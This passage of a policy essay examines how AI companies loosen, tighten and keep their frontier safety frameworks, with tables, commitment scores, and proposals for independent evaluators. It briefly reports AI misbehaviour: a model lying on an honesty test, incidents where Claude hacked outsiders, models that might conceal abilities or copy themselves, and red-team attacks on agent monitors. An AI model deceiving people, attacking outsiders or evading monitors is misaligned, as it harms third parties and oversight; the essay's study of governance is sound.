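Some later revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public text. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. However, a review the Trust requests can remain private.

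Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, tightened some requirements and loosened others. Anthropic must now disclose that it has removed something from a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all regular staff, only to at least 200 employees, and it may divide the report among several outside reviewers. Anthropic says it is limiting access because some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

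The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In version 2.2, the first threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Version 3.0 replaced it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if either AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a comparable cost, or AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automation.

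Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because new ideas were running out, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the speed of research, but this would not count toward the threshold because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue as it is, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The clarification is reasonable, but it also rules out a reading that would have triggered compulsory review sooner.

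### OpenAI's second version

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped testing specifically for persuasion and added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old policy allowed release. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion risk through its terms of service instead, by restricting political campaigning and monitoring how people use its models.

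Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The first provision was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old ratings already measured the risk that remained after safeguards. The provision about rivals did loosen the framework. OpenAI said that before using it, the company would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

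OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision sharpened the framework's focus and strengthened its requirements, which is partly fair. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

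In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI probably added this risk because the European code requires companies to consider it.

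OpenAI is rewriting its main safety framework again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, discussed a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite was under way and that new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. The rewrite could make the rules stricter or looser, and OpenAI has strong reasons for both.

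### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

Few companies explain their revisions as fully as Anthropic does. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as part of a larger study for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit.

They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each framework receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

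| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. These gaps are hard to excuse as a lack of scientific knowledge, since banks and airlines have had both for decades.

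The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document can score lower than a careless one with a long document. A threshold earns credit even if it is too high to catch anything. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that did well on governance. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2, so they still reflect the pause commitment.

The version comparisons depend less on the scoring system because anyone can check the wording. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify the police "immediately" also became "may notify". The final version removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber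 tests were above those thresholds.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 were often matters of wording too:

| Subject | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
| Safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
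| Monitoring after release | Four named kinds of evidence | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help to justify deployment |

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may simplify its public text while improving its private practice, or may have learned that an old rule was badly designed. Outsiders can't tell whether either explains a change unless the company publishes its reasons.

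Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges it an improvement overall, particularly for its new type of capability level and higher security standard. The review also describes the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

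### Competitor clauses

These frameworks let a company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's 2024 exception and OpenAI's 2025 exception let each company lower its safeguards after a rival has gone ahead without them. Google DeepMind's framework lets it weigh its own risk against that of competitors when it decides whether to deploy a model. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it no longer applies once another company has released a model with the same dangerous ability.

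Companies have a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, withholding a similar model prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Stelling and colleagues, argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies. The danger is that each company will treat the others' latest concession as the new standard.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Five companies revise their frameworks one after another, and each accepts 1.2 times as much risk as the one before. The last column shows the result if no company may exceed 1.5 times the starting level.

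| Revision | Risk relative to the start, no ceiling | Risk with a fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.50 |

No single company raises the accepted risk by much, but together they raise it to about 2.5 times its original level. The example assumes that companies can measure risk on a common scale and see how much their rivals accept, which they cannot do in practice. It also assumes that each company uses its full allowance, compares itself with the latest revision rather than the original level, and never lowers the risk it accepts.

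If each company may instead only match the previous one, the accepted risk stays at 1. But companies have to guess how careful their rivals are. If each overestimates the risk its rival accepts by 10%, five rounds of honest matching raise the level to 1.61. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a company to stay more protective than its rival, prevents this gradual climb but still allows a single large jump. For example, if a reckless rival is at 3, a company at 1 can go up to 2.7 and still be 10% below it.

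A limit on risk keeps companies from accepting more and more of it only if they can't raise the limit. The closest thing to such a limit in Anthropic's policy was the promise to keep risk at acceptable levels, which Anthropic removed. A limit also doesn't constrain competitors who never adopted it, which is the problem Anthropic complains about.

Competitor clauses can also strengthen safeguards, and Anthropic included three clauses meant to do so in version 3.0. If the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. If even one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort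 to match it, though not necessarily through a delay.

The conditions for a delay are hard to meet. The matching rule doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or secretive, and in a close race Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lead. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it believed a rival was careless. Now it has to slow down only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so uncertainty about competitors, which used to favour caution, now mostly favours going ahead.

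### Which changes look like erosion

Whether a change counts as erosion depends on whether the company published its reasons, whether the old rule was about to become burdensome, and whether something equivalent replaced it.

| Change | Reasons published | Timing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: exception widened to cover competitors | Not in the changelog | Seven months before the first use of ASL-3 | A promise to admit the risk and press for regulation |
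| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion tests dropped | In general terms | Models had reached the highest rating allowed for release | Usage rules and monitoring |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from security standard | Yes | The month ASL-3 came into use | None announced |
| xAI, August 2025: thresholds and outside testing removed | No clear ones | After Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds | None for outside testing |
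| Google DeepMind, September 2025: vaguer wording and a competitor clause | No clear ones | No obvious trigger | Partial, in April 2026 |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause commitment dropped | At length | Before any pause, but with a threshold close | Risk Reports and a Roadmap |

xAI's revision looks most like erosion because it fails all three tests. The change to Anthropic's security standard is harder to classify. The company gave a specific reason that experts can dispute, but it made the standard easier to meet in the very month it had to start meeting it.

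The timing of version 3.0 is suspicious in one respect. According to its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded on 10 February 2026 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating junior research work, though this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned AI. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation two weeks later. In Anthropic's defence, it had just published a report on the sabotage risk from that model, which covered some of what the full case would have, and its staff had been discussing a new policy for a year.

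One of Anthropic's stated reasons, that it had learned its thresholds were ambiguous, was a good ground for revision. But its main argument was that it could not accept the consequences of stopping while competitors continued. That is competitive pressure, so dropping the pause commitment was at least partly erosion, even though the company was open about it.

As a replacement, the Risk Reports give outsiders more information but do not require Anthropic to hold back a model it considers too dangerous. The new policy includes one real check. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. They can refuse, but except in the few cases covered by the competitor clauses, Anthropic has not set a level of risk at which they must refuse.

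## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, but checking whether a company follows either one is much harder, because its model testing, security work and release decisions happen out of public view.

The first comprehensive check covered an earlier and broader set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

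### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need the weights.

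A company earned a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

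| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Have experts attack models to find their flaws | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
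| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues also report an average of 23%, calculated with full marks for the data company Palantir instead of none. The average in the first row is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the highest average for any commitment.

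A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could score zero with an excellent but secret programme against insider threats, while another could earn the point by describing a mediocre one. Although secrecy is easiest to excuse in security, each of the three criteria on model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

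A point doesn't prove much either, since it depends on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a good step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell the models. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely.

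### Disputes over companies' own frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, so breaches should be easier to identify. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed further commitments, under which the major American developers promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether they do. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's main complaints and the companies' responses.

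xAI is the clearest case of a company breaking its safety commitments. It published the final version of its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. In the framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

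xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do. And if xAI meant to exempt coding models, it had just had the chance to write that down.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the score is just inside the company's limit only if it measures how often the model lies. Auditors in Gujarat also reported a suspicious number of pollution readings just under the legal limit, but one score isn't enough to show a similar pattern at xAI.

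Whether OpenAI kept its commitments depends on how one reads its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

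OpenAI defended itself by saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work alone over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading would also make the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to test for.

The dispute with Google is about a missing safety report. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

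A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had done additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven. Google's first answer is weak even if it is accurate, because the framework refers to an increase in performance, and the score had more than doubled. The second answer is better, because if Google did run new tests, it may have kept its promise, though no one outside the company could see that it had.

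Nobody outside these companies can settle such disputes before a model comes out. When Entrust said it had misinterpreted the rules for website certificates, Google could reject the excuse and stop trusting the company's certificates, but no one has that power over Google when it interprets its own safety framework.

Some lapses may never be disputed, because they would happen while the company is still testing a model. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but outsiders can't easily check.

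These cases come from a group that looks for breaches, so they do not show how often companies break their frameworks. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that external assessments of compliance were still limited.

A company can also keep a promise that requires very little of it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet this requirement. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and is largely based on practices it had followed for years.

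Gallagher objects that the document sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies. The more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic could still change at will, as it did when it removed the pause commitment.

### Amodei, Calvin and the cost of caution

Anthropic has also restricted itself when it would have been easier not to. In May 2025 it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards that its policy then required. Even Mowshowitz, who objected strongly when Anthropic later removed its pause commitment, accepts that it put these safeguards in place.

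In February 2026 Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at exploiting flaws in software. It gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and waited until it had stronger safeguards, in June, to make them generally available. Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its policy in February, so no cyber threshold in the policy required this delay.

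In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Mythos delay while defending the company against Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The argument began with a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that parts of the draft could be improved and that the company would revise the language on overriding state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill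 Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his full statement.

Calvin thought this reply still missed the heart of the issue. He listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, goes through them with Amodei's answers:

- Four concerned the speed at which Anthropic was building AI. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his public call for a slower pace.
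- Two concerned its commitments, namely the loss of the pause commitment and the weaker framework for legal compliance. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.
- Three concerned its public conduct. They were the leaked bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these better and took responsibility.

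Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost. They included delaying Mythos, supporting SB 53, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, clashing with the US Department of War, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He also mentioned biological filters so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. In his view, these costs far outweighed Calvin's list.

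The two lists are hard to compare. Only a few of Amodei's items involve holding back a model or limiting what it will do, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much the company gave up by doing so. Being generous with stock also doesn't answer a complaint about a dropped commitment. But Calvin's list mixes commitments with ordinary growth, and a company can build chips and still be careful about what it releases.

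Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. The Mythos delay could be one such case, since carelessly releasing a powerful hacking tool might have led the government to intervene. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173* shows that this risk was real. It describes how the Trump administration suspended another Anthropic model, Fable, in June 2026 over a jailbreak. The suspension is not evidence of voluntary restraint, because the government imposed it.

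### The pause of November 2026

Nearly six weeks after replying to Calvin, Amodei announced further delays. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is the optimistic theory of competition described earlier, applied to job candidates instead of buyers. Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name the practice partly to show that they would fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

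Some news reports ran the delays together, but they affect different stages of a model's life:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".
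- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it.

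Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, less than two weeks after they began trading. One morning's price can't show whether the delay was profitable, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if caution does raise a company's value, Amodei is right that market forces can reward it, and the delay looks less like a sacrifice.

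Anthropic also asked less of itself than of the industry, as it had in version 3.0 of its policy. Amodei wants developers to have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

### Why a rule makes restraint more informative

The strictness of a company's written promises is a poor guide to its behaviour. xAI had a numerical limit and released a model that exceeded it within a week, while Anthropic paused without having committed to do so. A precise promise does help outsiders recognise a failure, and one-off restraint gives them no comparable way to do so.

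Suppose that over five years a company builds ten models with inadequate safeguards. It publicly delays three and releases the other seven on schedule. The public sees three examples of caution. If the company had promised to delay any model whose filters missed more than 1% of dangerous requests in an outside test, the public could also see that it had broken that promise seven times.

Without a rule, a company can also choose to be cautious when caution does little to weaken its competitive position. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models when it believed it was several months ahead. By October, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws. A delay made with a large lead is weak evidence of what the company would do with a small lead, when a pause commitment is meant to apply.

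Outsiders also can't judge why such a pause ends. Amodei says the classifiers fall short of a standard but hasn't given a figure they must reach. If Anthropic releases the models in February, the reason could be that its filters improved or that a competitor released something better.

Delaying a model when nothing requires a delay reveals more about a company's motives than following a rule does. The company also has no threshold that it might be tempted to deny crossing, which was the problem Karnofsky described. But motives can change, especially in a company that now has public shareholders. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. Until he does, a competitor deciding whether to slow down too can't count on Anthropic to delay a model again.

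## What the evidence suggests for the governance of AI safety frameworks

A written rule gives competitors and the public more assurance than a one-off delay only if the company cannot rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. At present, the leading companies can rewrite their rules fairly easily.

### Who can change a framework today

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company, but their role in amendments is only advisory. Version 3.4 of the policy does not require a supermajority or a waiting period for changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may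 not see a change until it already applies.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic, by contrast, needs its board's approval before making changes. It is also unclear how much internal expertise OpenAI has kept. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

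Google DeepMind is the least specific of the three. In 2025 it replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function," so outsiders have little idea who would need to agree to a change.

### A higher bar for weakening than for strengthening

The two-thirds rule for LEED kept the wood criterion in place in 2010 although most voters wanted to change it, and the old organic rule made an exemption easier to end than to keep. An AI company could likewise let a simple majority of its board tighten the framework but require more support to loosen it.

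Requiring a supermajority of the board would probably achieve little by itself. On a board of seven, a two-thirds rule means five votes instead of four, and directors who answer to the same shareholders tend to vote together. The FSC's chambers are a better model because their members want different things. Anthropic's equivalent would be to let the Trust veto any loosening of its safety framework. The Trust must already approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky.

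The easiest way around such a rule is to call a loosening a clarification. When Anthropic published version 3.1, it told readers that neither of the two main updates significantly changed the policy's substance. It repeated this in the changelog, but added that the new definition of the threshold for AI research involved "some substantive changes". Somebody outside management would have to decide which amendments count as loosening. A company could also leave the framework unchanged and create an alternative to it, as USGBC did with its pilot credit.

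A more serious difficulty is that many revisions loosen some commitments and tighten others. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose more about its redactions but allowed it to show the full Risk Report to fewer employees. The Trust would need to vote on each change separately. Otherwise, management could get an unpopular loosening approved by bundling it with a welcome improvement.

### Exceptions that expire

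Brewers found organic hops once they knew that their exemption from using them would end. Competitor clauses in AI frameworks, which let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival has done so, have no such deadline. If they did, and OpenAI released a model with weaker safeguards because a rival already had, it might have six months to restore the stronger ones, unless an independent body agreed that the rival's model still posed the same danger.

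The closest existing arrangement is Anthropic's Risk Report. In each report, the company must discuss noteworthy cases where its protections differed from its earlier descriptions, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This opens these departures to discussion, but they continue if nobody objects.

A company could routinely renew its exceptions, or turn one into the normal rule just before it lapsed. The USDA did something similar when it reversed the organic default by publishing a notice.

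Expiring exceptions also work badly for a model the public already uses. A company can't take back model weights it has published. If it instead runs the model on its own computers, thousands of customers may have built products on it by the time the exception ends, and they will press for a renewal. Expiring exceptions seem better suited to training and internal use, which the company can stop without cutting off customers.

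### Reviewers the company neither picks nor pays

Auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when the factories neither chose nor paid them, although the experiment also introduced random checks and accuracy bonuses. AI companies have moved partway towards this arrangement. Anthropic still selects the outside reviewers of a Risk Report, but the Trust must approve them. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies.

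METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, has done much of this work. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on the goodwill of any one company. It has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of the company's first Risk Report on automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its models were being used, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

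#### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators began working inside two of the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

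Access has already produced useful findings. METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

Publication is the weaker part. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason but also suits its commercial interests. In the pilot covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI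 removed almost nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. The two assessments addressed different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive. It may mean that evidence about the speed of AI research is both the most sensitive and the most important.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. If METR had lacked that right, readers could have mistaken a redacted report for a complete one.

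#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that what OpenAI said about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

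Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone working with an outside evaluator may well share something the company considers confidential. OpenAI did not break with METR, which published its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later and was among the evaluators OpenAI announced in November. But employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less. Agreements with evaluators should therefore specify what staff may tell them and protect staff who stay within those limits.

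#### Auditors who compete on price

Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill would have made outside evaluation more common without making it very independent. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department, and the AI company could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft set no licensing standards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a prediction by the legal researcher Charlie Bullock that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The evidence from Gujarat and New York's garages supports his prediction, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes for repeat business.

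The Gujarat system would be hard to copy exactly. Researchers there could assign auditors at random to hundreds of factories, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. These evaluators also handle valuable secrets. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A common fund and regular rotation between companies would still be possible with four or five evaluators.

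### Published reasons for every change

ISEAL expects the owner of a standard to explain how it dealt with comments on a revision, and SBTi published a long account of why it changed each draft. Among AI companies, Anthropic comes closest to this practice. Its policy page has marked-up comparisons of most recent versions, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. For example, in October 2026 Anthropic completed a goal on finding ways around its own biological filters, almost three months early.

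A company's published reasons for changing its rules can reveal erosion even when the company doesn't see it that way. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval and dropped its fixed safety margin in October 2024, it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the margin. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right about both, but readers could see from its explanation that it had failed to follow two of its rules before relaxing them. A marked-up copy of the policy alone would not have shown those failures.

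Laws now require some explanation. These are the main provisions:

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What a company must do when it changes its framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California, whose law New York largely followed when it amended the act |
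| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days |

Neither state law forbids a company from weakening its framework. A developer in California can remove a safeguard as long as it explains why and then follows the new version. The European code is stricter because signatories must cover certain risks, including harmful manipulation, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The companies still write the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

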